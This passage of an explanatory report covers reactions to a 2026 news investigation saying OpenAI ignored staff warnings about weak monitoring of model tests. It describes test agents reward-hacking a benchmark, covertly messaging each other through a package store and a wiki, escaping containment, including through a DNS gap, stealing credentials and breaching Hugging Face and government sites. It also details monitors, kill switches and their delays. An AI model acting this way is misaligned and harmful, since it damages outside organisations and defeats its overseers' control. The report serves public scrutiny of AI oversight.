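# Reactions to the September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI ignored internal safety warnings

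## What happened at OpenAI and what The New York Times reported

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, an investigation of the maker of ChatGPT by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. The article reported that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests on the company's newest AI models, and that the executives had pressed ahead to release the models on time. Some months after the warning, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and attacked other organisations. OpenAI had already admitted in August that its staff missed technical alarms before that breach. The article added that employees had put their worries in writing to people with the power to act on them.

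The models involved worked mostly as agents, which take a task and carry it out on a computer by themselves, running programs or opening web pages, until they finish or give up. OpenAI tests its agents in a test environment, a closed computer system meant to keep them from reaching anything outside. Monitoring means that people or software watch what a model does during a test so that someone can stop it. Journalists who write that models "went rogue" mean that the models took harmful actions nobody had told them to take; the phrase does not imply any particular intent. The report concerns both security, which protects systems and data from intrusion, and safety, which keeps a model from causing harm. A poorly monitored test of a model that can hack is a problem for both.

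### What OpenAI was testing

The breach grew out of routine testing. Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures what the model can do to decide which safeguards the public version needs. One of these tests, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must find a weakness in a piece of software and exploit it to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". In a technical account published on August 26, OpenAI said it wanted to know the upper limit of its models' ability, so it ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop its public models from pursuing high-risk hacking.

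In July 2026, OpenAI had highly capable models with reduced safeguards working on hacking problems, and relied on the test environment to contain them. Models need to install software to do their work, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store that could fetch software packages from the internet. OpenAI did not intend the models to use the store to browse the internet freely or communicate with one another.

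Two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of comparable size that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1). IM1 did most of the damage. When OpenAI first admitted its part on July 21, it described IM1 as "an even more capable pre-release model" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI (2026) clarified that IM1 was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

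### How the models came to attack Hugging Face

The trouble started two months earlier, in training. On May 12, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter summary posted alongside the technical account, describes the result as an unintended message board. Agents that should have worked alone used it to swap information, including ways to get onto the internet, and by May 26 some of them had got online.

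Staff noticed parts of this at the time. In late May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on July 4 the package store crashed under the volume of agent activity. Investigators found the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access and closed the gaps it knew of. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response had still not understood that the agents were communicating, or what that meant.

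Agents escaped again a day later, on July 8, when IM1 agents that were stuck on their tasks found a new way to leave messages and agents regained access to the internet. Several inferred that Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the test. On July 10, one agent found 14 credentials for Hugging Face users' accounts exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had permission to add and change material on the platform, then posted the credentials on the message board for the other agents.

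Between July 11 and July 13, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part, repeating one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset. Along the way, agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform.

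Nobody had told the models to attack any of these companies. OpenAI says they were cheating. Models in training are rewarded for right answers, and they often learn to get the reward without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's models had good reason to look for shortcuts in ExploitGym, because they had never produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach, 93% came from that group. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they could work out from code on the internet. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a solver found the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the intrusion earned them no points.

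The company also published fragments of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, some of which concerns whether their actions were allowed. One agent wrote that an attack on an outside platform was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took the message as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and at some points agents acted to stop the transfer of private data.

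Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before anyone had identified whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, when agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's research network. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On July 20, OpenAI staff connected the two events and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

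An earlier account gives OpenAI's alarm less credit. It comes from a talk that Michael Dalton, a security engineer at the company, gave in early August at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports him saying that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. In both accounts, Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it.

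The part of the August account most relevant to the employees' warning concerns monitoring. By its own account, OpenAI already had a kind of monitoring it considered effective, using software that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working) and flags signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI concluded that the system in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, had it been running in July. The company reached that conclusion with hindsight, and it had tuned its monitors to the behaviour it was looking for.

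OpenAI published two slightly different admissions on the same day about the early signs that staff had seen. It wrote in the summary that these signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical account it used "could" instead of "should". Sabin put it more harshly in Axios that afternoon, writing that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own conclusions. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the terms of that outside review. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out the separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

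### The disclosures of September

Fortune raised the point in early September because of another case, in which researchers found that OpenAI agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had probably known about it and shut the agents down. OpenAI had apparently not disclosed the activity.

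The next reports concerned government websites. On September 23, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The same day, The New York Times described several attempted or successful intrusions that the research lab Transluce had helped identify. That article, which predates the one at issue here, is summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI AI agents attempted unauthorized website hacks*. On September 25, OpenAI made its own disclosure about American government sites, which the Associated Press covered in Huamani and Burke (2026), *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. On September 29, the security news site The Record published further details of the Australian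 cases in Smalley and Greig (2026), *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

| Website | When, in 2026 | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico, digital library | May 25–26 | Attempt failed | The Jerusalem Post |
| Data USA, a public store of education and employment data | May 28 | Attempt failed | The Jerusalem Post |
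| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | An agent gained unauthorised access to files | The Jerusalem Post |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | No private information taken; OpenAI considered the access consistent with public use | The Jerusalem Post; Smalley and Greig |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics; Victorian Department of Health | Date not given | Breaches that OpenAI acknowledged | Smalley and Greig |
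| US Securities and Exchange Commission (two sites); Census Bureau data | Dates not given | Agents accessed public information | Huamani and Burke |
| US Department of Education, civil rights office | Summer | A rudimentary attempt failed | Huamani and Burke; Smalley and Greig |

The incidents that Transluce identified differ from the Hugging Face breach in July, when OpenAI had asked its models to demonstrate hacking skills. The agents that tried to get into the university and government sites in May and June were supposed to collect ordinary data, and they turned to hacking unprompted when they ran into obstacles. The Jerusalem Post, citing the same Times article, reported that Transluce's web data pointed to attempts as early as March.

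The incidents varied widely in severity. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, OpenAI found no use of the agency's credentials and no access to non-public information, and it described most of the activity it had reviewed as routine research on public web pages. Transluce also reported suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several state governments, but said it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on September 25 that the Hugging Face breach "is still the most severe event we've seen".

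The Medicare case was more serious, though accounts differ on how sensitive the portal was. The Jerusalem Post describes the agency as one that handles non-sensitive health statistics. Smalley and Greig write that the portal contained private information, but that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Much of the Australian anger was about how long OpenAI took to disclose the suspected breaches. It learned of them in mid-August and notified the Medicare agency on September 10, and Albanese complained that it had done so only through an email to a generic government inbox. OpenAI apologised to Australia on September 29, the same day as the report, but the apology responded to the Australian complaints and did not address the employees' warnings.

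By that Tuesday OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models and decided to withhold a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The two employees and their emails

The Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted the report's central claim in English in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's AI went rogue, worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests needed to go forward "as quickly as possible" so that the models would come out on time. The two said OpenAI then introduced no additional security protocols, and the reporters write in their opening paragraph that the employees "were ignored."

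The passage describes the employees' concern about monitoring "during testing to gauge the technology's sophistication and to secure the models", which is grammatically ambiguous. Either the tests had those two purposes, or the monitoring was too weak to serve them. Chinese translations differ. Yang Liang's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), published on the technology site DoNews, takes the words to describe the purpose of the tests. In *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), the employees fear that the company can neither assess how advanced the models are nor keep them secure. That would be a graver warning, since it would mean executives had heard that the tests were not serving their basic purpose.

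The reporters present the emails as part of a pattern in which OpenAI did not prioritise security, a judgement they attribute to employees and independent security researchers. In the longer version carried by Phoenix, two employees say that staff had for months been raising possible security problems in model testing, including insufficient monitoring. Staff had also asked whether the software OpenAI uses to manage its everyday security had weaknesses. The two employees say the company either disregarded each question or moved too slowly. "Too slowly" is a milder charge than the headline's, since OpenAI may eventually have acted in some cases. The rest of the article covers outside researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's systems and about a dozen incidents in which its models broke into organisations or tried to.

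OpenAI employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Both Chinese versions give this account. They use the word *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety, so the translation alone does not show whether the employees also meant decisions about how models behave. Stuckey's title suggests they meant only security.

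The published text does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the two employees' emails or sent the reply about release dates. The passage on the emails refers only to "top executives" and "OpenAI executives", and the passage on who made decisions describes a general arrangement.

### What the claim rests on

The New York Times attributes the employees' worries about monitoring to messages that its reporters viewed. This is the best-supported part of the claim, because the messages show that someone at OpenAI wrote down these worries before the breach, unless they were misdated or forged, and there is no sign of either. The statement that no new protocols followed comes from the workers themselves, whom the newspaper did not name, explaining that they were not authorised to speak publicly on sensitive matters.

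The article does not make clear whether its reporters read the executives' replies. They give no source for the sentence describing the replies, but it comes directly after the description of the emails, and they later refer to "exchanges" between employees and executives, so they may well have read both sides. Only a paraphrase of the replies is public. A manager who wrote that a test must stay on schedule may have said more in the same message, for instance about existing safeguards, or may have been blunter than the paraphrase suggests.

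The claim that nothing came of the warning comes from the people who sent it. They were well placed to know whether anyone changed the tests they had complained about, but it was harder for them to know whether OpenAI had tightened monitoring on another team. None of the people the article quotes by name describes the emails or the reply.

Many details that would help to judge the claim remain unpublished, including the full emails, their dates, their recipients, the executives who answered, and the models and tests that the employees had in mind. The missing dates matter most, because "months before" counts back from when OpenAI's AI went rogue, which could mean the first known hacking attempts in March, the first unauthorised internet access in May or the breach in July. Freedman's social media post announcing the article narrows the range only a little, placing the alarms months before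 "the Hugging Face incident and related A.I. cyberattacks". The AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced the post the same day in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

The dates of the emails would also show how closely the warning was connected with IM1, the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI began the relevant training runs for IM1 and other research models in May and June, so if the employees wrote before then, they were probably not writing about IM1. The executives' reason also fits IM1 poorly, because OpenAI never planned to release that prototype and had no release date to meet for it. The emails were more likely about how OpenAI monitored its tests in general. The warning would then be relevant to the breach because it concerned the company's usual practice, but it would not have predicted that particular accident. No published source connects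 the two employees with the internal team that noticed the message board in late May.

On November 4, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people familiar with the matter, who described staff concerns about OpenAI's security practices dating back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room prompted the article, and that is a very different issue from the monitoring of AI models. The five accounts make it more plausible that employees repeatedly raised security concerns, but they do not confirm the two emails or the executives' answer.

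## OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered the report in comments that the reporters included in the article. Two Chinese versions, by 凤凰网 and 杨, give his comments most fully. 이 (2026) gives a shorter version in Korean in *NYT “오픈AI가 가장 심각”…직원이 AI 보안문제 경고했지만 묵살?*, an article for the newspaper Herald Economy.

In the Chinese versions, Pusateri said that OpenAI was committed to safety and took every safety report or concern seriously. Pusateri said the company had internal channels for raising problems and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. It kept improving its practices as its models became more capable, but recognised that it had to move faster. Pusateri added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was making changes to strengthen safety in research and testing.

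### What Pusateri denied and what he conceded

Only OpenAI's point about outside researchers directly contradicts the report, in which researchers said that the company at first dismissed them. In one of two cases the article describes, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had used a model made by Anthropic, a rival developer, to find a way into OpenAI's systems. The flaw could have exposed staff conversations on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Hacktron's researchers said that OpenAI first questioned their methods, and the reporters saw a message in which Stuckey, the chief information security officer, disparaged the lengths the researchers had gone to. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

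The other case dates from September. The Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for such reports. An attacker who had already broken into someone's device could have used the flaw to read all of that person's ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

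Pusateri's claim of immediate action is hard to reconcile with Wardle's experience of the official route, though it fits what happened once Wardle reached people he knew. The Hacktron case is less clear because the published accounts give no date for the repair. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw quickly, while it was still arguing about how Hacktron had found it.

Pusateri was much vaguer about the employees' warning. His assurance that OpenAI takes concerns seriously comes closest to denying the headline, but it describes a general practice and does not mention the two emails. An executive can take a warning seriously and still decide to go ahead with a test, so the assurance could be true even if everything the employees said is also true. The commitment to safety also does not address their complaint, which was about what executives chose when a release date was at stake.

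The existence of internal channels does not address the complaint either. According to the report, the employees' warning reached top executives, who wrote back, so whatever went wrong happened after they received it.

Pusateri's admission that OpenAI had to move faster comes close to conceding the employees' milder charge, that the company had acted too slowly on some of the questions staff raised. The admission does not cover their more serious charge, that executives had disregarded other questions. Both Chinese versions include the admission, but the Korean version leaves it out.

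Pusateri also conceded something when he said that OpenAI was strengthening its research and testing, since the employees had written about weak monitoring of tests. He did not say that the tests had been inadequate when the employees wrote, or that anyone had told the executives so. The Korean version uses the word for safety to describe OpenAI's general commitment and the word for security to describe the changes to testing, while the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. But the Korean version condenses the statement heavily, so its wording is weak evidence of what Pusateri said in English.

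Pusateri does not dispute in any of the three versions that the emails exist, that executives answered as the report describes, or that no new protocols followed. His silence does not confirm these claims, because companies often decline to discuss internal messages and newspapers rarely print a spokesperson's comments in full. When Reuters asked in November about older complaints from staff, another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, also defended the security programme in general terms.

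### What the executives have said

None of these versions quotes a reply from Altman, Brockman or Stuckey. OpenAI's news pages show no sign of one either. The *Security* page's post from September 30, the day after the report, is about a campaign to copy the company's models. None of the posts listed on the *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 has a title that refers to the report. One of the three may still have replied elsewhere, such as on social media.

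Brockman, the company's president, had spoken about the breach itself before the report. In July he suggested to journalists in New York that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In August he published a long blog post for security teams, which The Next Web covered under the headline *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

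Both remarks attribute the breach to the models' unexpected ability. The employees had complained that the models weren't being watched closely enough, and a company has more reason to watch its models during tests if it finds them hard to measure. Brockman's admission may help explain the executives' decision, though. If they underestimated the models' hacking ability, a gap in monitoring would have looked less dangerous.

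Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came closer to the subject of the employees' warnings in an interview with MIT Technology Review. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), published on Newsroom America on September 30, summarizes the interview. Chen gave it on the day OpenAI published its account of a new escape, this time from a training environment. The New York Times article dates that account to the previous week, so Chen could not have been replying to the article.

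Chen said the hacks were accidents that happened while he was in charge, during tests of experimental models. He said the known cases were a single cluster in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. He added that the company now monitored all its training runs and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training. Chen admitted the problems with testing more plainly than Pusateri's statement did.

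The idea of a single cluster fits poorly with Transluce's evidence of hacking attempts in March and the new escape in September. OpenAI has said it is reviewing logs of agent activity back to January 2026. If it publishes the results, they could show when the incidents began, and so how much the executives could have known when the employees wrote to them.

### What OpenAI had done before the report

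OpenAI's actions are a stronger defense than what Pusateri said. By September 29 it had interrupted training twice, extended its monitoring and given up the planned release of a major model, all of which slowed its work. These measures followed the July breach, so they cannot show how executives treated the employees' warning when it arrived. But they are evidence against the idea that OpenAI still put speed first when the report appeared.

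On August 18, OpenAI announced tighter isolation and continuous monitoring of its research models, the measure that bears most directly on the employees' complaint. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a system that inspects tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was the breach, and the other was that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

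Also in August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of the sources in AsiaOne. OpenAI later said that 25% of its "product engineers" had taken part in a security sprint, a short burst of work to find and fix weaknesses. The job titles differ, but the two descriptions probably refer to the same effort. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how a company-wide sprint grew into a permanent system called the Defense Factory. Software investigates each reported weakness, merges duplicates, tests whether an attacker could exploit the weakness and makes sure someone is responsible for the repair. Another check follows after the fix.

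This work addresses the staff's questions about OpenAI's everyday security, and if every finding has an owner, a report like Wardle's should not wait so long. The work does less to improve monitoring. Better-secured servers make it harder for an agent to get out, as the agents that took over the package store did, but they don't show what a model is doing during a test.

The new monitoring soon detected a real escape. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that on September 20 an agent in training was working on a search exercise. The agent used a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours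 to stop the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds in its headline that the company's kill switch failed.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the escape route with two independent layers. The company had become much better at detecting escapes since July, when agents attacked Hugging Face for days before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. It had improved less at stopping agents after detecting them. The review that followed also found earlier unauthorised internet connections that nobody had noticed at the time. The accounts include no dates for these connections, which may predate the August monitoring.

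On September 28, the day before the report, OpenAI took two further steps. One was to propose "safety cases", a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in which a company must argue from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. If OpenAI applied the same rule to its tests, somebody would have to write down how each test was monitored, and executives could not easily leave a complaint like the employees' unanswered.

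OpenAI's other step was to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to 凤凰网, the company said it would not release the model because researchers had raised safety concerns. 杨 describes the researchers as OpenAI's own and the release as postponed. Either way, the decision is the closest parallel to the employees' case, except that this time the company gave up its release plan after researchers objected. Such concerns could therefore hold back an important product in late September, but it is unclear whether they could have done so in the spring, before the breach had embarrassed the company. OpenAI continued to release models, and on October 26 it published safety information for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series.

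Altman had also reportedly put off OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027, saying he wanted to concentrate on AI safety concerns. Such a delay is expensive, although OpenAI was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion privately in the meantime.

No source suggests that OpenAI timed its last announcements around the article, though it could have, since Pusateri's comments show that the company knew about the article before it appeared. The September pause began nine days before publication.

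### What OpenAI did after the report

No source attributes any of the later measures to the report either. Where OpenAI has explained them, it has cited the breach and other incidents involving its agents. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published after the report, said the company's models had "circumvented controls intended to isolate them" and concluded that the whole industry needed stronger standards.

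In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). That closes off routes like the package store, which the agents behind the breach had used to get online. The change is a containment measure, whereas the employees had complained about monitoring.

OpenAI's next announcement, on November 2, concerned its ordinary security. Researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, would work with its teams and models in a new security sprint. The company also promised to more than quadruple its rewards for critical bug bounty reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) noted the next day that OpenAI had not given the new amounts or a start date for the sprint. Larger rewards would address Wardle's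 complaint that $500 was too little, but not his complaint about the delay.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives the fullest account of how the company now monitors its models. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when staff use it for real work) and external deployment (when customers do). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. OpenAI says this stage calls for particular caution because the models have not finished their safety training and because training involves too many actions for people to check one by one. Researchers also sometimes run models on a larger scale than customers do. In one case, they set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

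According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI monitors everything that frontier models generate in research and internal deployment. Research includes testing, so this measure comes closest to addressing the employees' complaint. At the time of the breach, OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover the evaluations in which the models escaped.

If a model does reach the internet, the new system automatically calls the security team and stops the job. The automatic stop matters because people had twice failed to act promptly. In June the on-call staff looked at a suspicious test run and let it continue, and in September they took hours to end the escape. OpenAI also keeps testing its containment by having groups of its strongest models look for a way out.

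On November 9, OpenAI introduced a separate tool for stopping research jobs, called the Control Room. It cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It operates in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into an experiment. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores its permission to run a model before checking again, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research jobs also stop.

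This kind of monitoring is less effective when a model cheats without writing its intention to do so in its chain of thought. OpenAI therefore tests how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release.

A model must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The review before internal deployment is especially important because staff can give the model access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code once it is deployed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. These reviews would have done little to stop the breach, since IM1 was a research prototype that was never due to move to the next stage. They could do more for employees who worry that the company is rushing a model out, because someone has to decide at each review whether the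 safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI has also given all employees a formal way to propose an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. The company says it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. This would have helped an employee who saw the agents' message board in May and thought outsiders should know about it. It offers less to someone like the two employees, who were worried about tests that had not yet gone wrong. That person would still depend on the internal channels Pusateri mentioned and on executives being willing to delay a test.

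Outsiders may be better placed to raise such a concern. In November, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to act as embedded assessors. Under the terms in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. An assessor that found nobody was properly watching a test could tell the public without going through the press, if its scope covered how OpenAI monitors its tests.

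## Former OpenAI employees

Five former OpenAI employees have drawn attention to the report or written about the conflict it describes between speed and caution. Only one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, appears in the article.

| Former employee | Left OpenAI | What they said or did | Connection with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | Criticised OpenAI's security and training practices | Quoted in the article |
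| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Wrote that unheeded warnings should be the baseline assumption for AI incidents | Posted on September 29, the day of publication |
| Steven Adler | By January 2025 | Reposted the story | Shared it without stating a view |
| Will DePue | April 2026 | Wrote that AI leaders cannot trade speed for security | None known; the post is undated |
| David Robinson | By early October 2026 | Published an essay on why he resigned | None known; the essay appeared on October 3 |

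Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. A comment under a post by William_S on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Kokotajlo as saying he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

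Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to the reporters before the article came out, so his comment is part of the report, not a reply to it. The reporters write that OpenAI's handling of security draws particular attention because its models account for the largest number of known cases of worrying behaviour. In the Chinese versions by 凤凰网 and 杨, Kokotajlo says this behaviour is in a sense OpenAI's own problem, because its security was very poor and its sloppy training had made the models prone to it. He adds that other AI companies were not much better.

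Careless training can teach a model to look for shortcuts, as the agents did in ExploitGym, and poor security lets it take those shortcuts outside the test environment. Kokotajlo does not mention monitoring or the two employees' emails in either version.

Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage led a team on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for advanced AI until he left. On September 29, he said that anyone who hears of an AI incident should assume that somebody inside the company had warned of the danger and that managers did nothing, unless the evidence points the other way. The date makes it very likely that he had the New York Times report in mind, but his remark is a general rule and adds no evidence about what happened at OpenAI.

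Adler's repost is even weaker evidence of his opinion, since people share articles for many reasons. When he quit, he warned more broadly that AI labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity (Fortune, 2025).

DePue, a former researcher, wrote on X that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". AsiaOne quotes the post in its November article. DePue was referring to protection against spying and theft, and said that leaders put speed first even when the intruders might be the greatest adversaries of the United States. The two employees were worried about the monitoring of models during tests, but both kinds of precaution take time and staff that could go into the next release.

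### Robinson's resignation

Robinson's criticism is the most detailed. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety team's work on transparency, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objects to OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge.

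Robinson accepts that trial and error used to work for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived" by it. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, includes longer extracts from Bloomberg's story. In them, he argues that trial and error makes some failures inevitable, and that the stakes of each failure grow with the models' abilities. He therefore wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", from companies that plan slowly and have enough layers of protection to survive a human mistake.

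*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives a fuller, if sensational, account of the essay. Robinson supports his case in the essay with a warning from Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on September 9 and sits on the Safety and Security Committee. He had written that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a serious risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

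Robinson also says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He suggests that AI companies borrow methods from those industries. Before they build much stronger systems, he wants them to develop the science to ensure that a model chooses safely when nobody is watching. This goes further than the two employees' complaint, because he wants models that would behave well even without monitoring to catch misbehavior.

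He had helped write the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. He expects the pressure for such changes to come from outside, because people who are always rushing towards a launch rarely get to consider a major change.

Reuters does not connect the essay with the report of September 29. OpenAI had already disclosed the failures that Robinson cites, the Hugging Face breach and the escape of September 20. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

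### The argument about speed

These statements suggest that competition could explain the executives' answer even if no one at OpenAI was reckless. In a close race, a delay sets a company back immediately, while the benefit of a safeguard is an accident that never happens. A manager weighing a fixed release date against an uncertain danger will usually keep the date, and each such decision can look reasonable by itself. This fits Robinson's description of his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

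If the explanation is right, replacing a few executives would not help much. The same decision would recur whenever the people responsible for a release date also judged whether a test was safe enough. Competitors under the same pressure would behave similarly, which fits Kokotajlo's remark about other companies.

Trial and error also becomes unfair to outsiders once models can attack them. OpenAI could study a chatbot's bad answer and improve the next version, but when its agents broke into Hugging Face, it learned from damage to another company, which had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests.

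News reports and OpenAI's own statements provide some of the evidence for this argument. The executives reportedly gave the release schedule as their reason for going ahead, and according to AsiaOne, some employees who had raised earlier security concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot" and promised significantly more computing power for monitoring its models' chains of thought. That promise suggests the company thinks it had devoted too little to monitoring.

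OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the former employees' argument, because a company that could not put caution ahead of a release date would not have made it. They could fairly answer that OpenAI slowed down only after a public accident, which is trial and error again, but they could dismiss any later restraint the same way. A more useful test would be whether OpenAI delays a model because of an internal warning when no recent accident has embarrassed it.

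Pressure to meet release dates also explains the breach less well than it explains the emails, because IM1 was a prototype with no release date. The pressure could still have affected IM1 indirectly, for example if researchers needed its results for a later product, but none of the five argues this.

### What former employees can know

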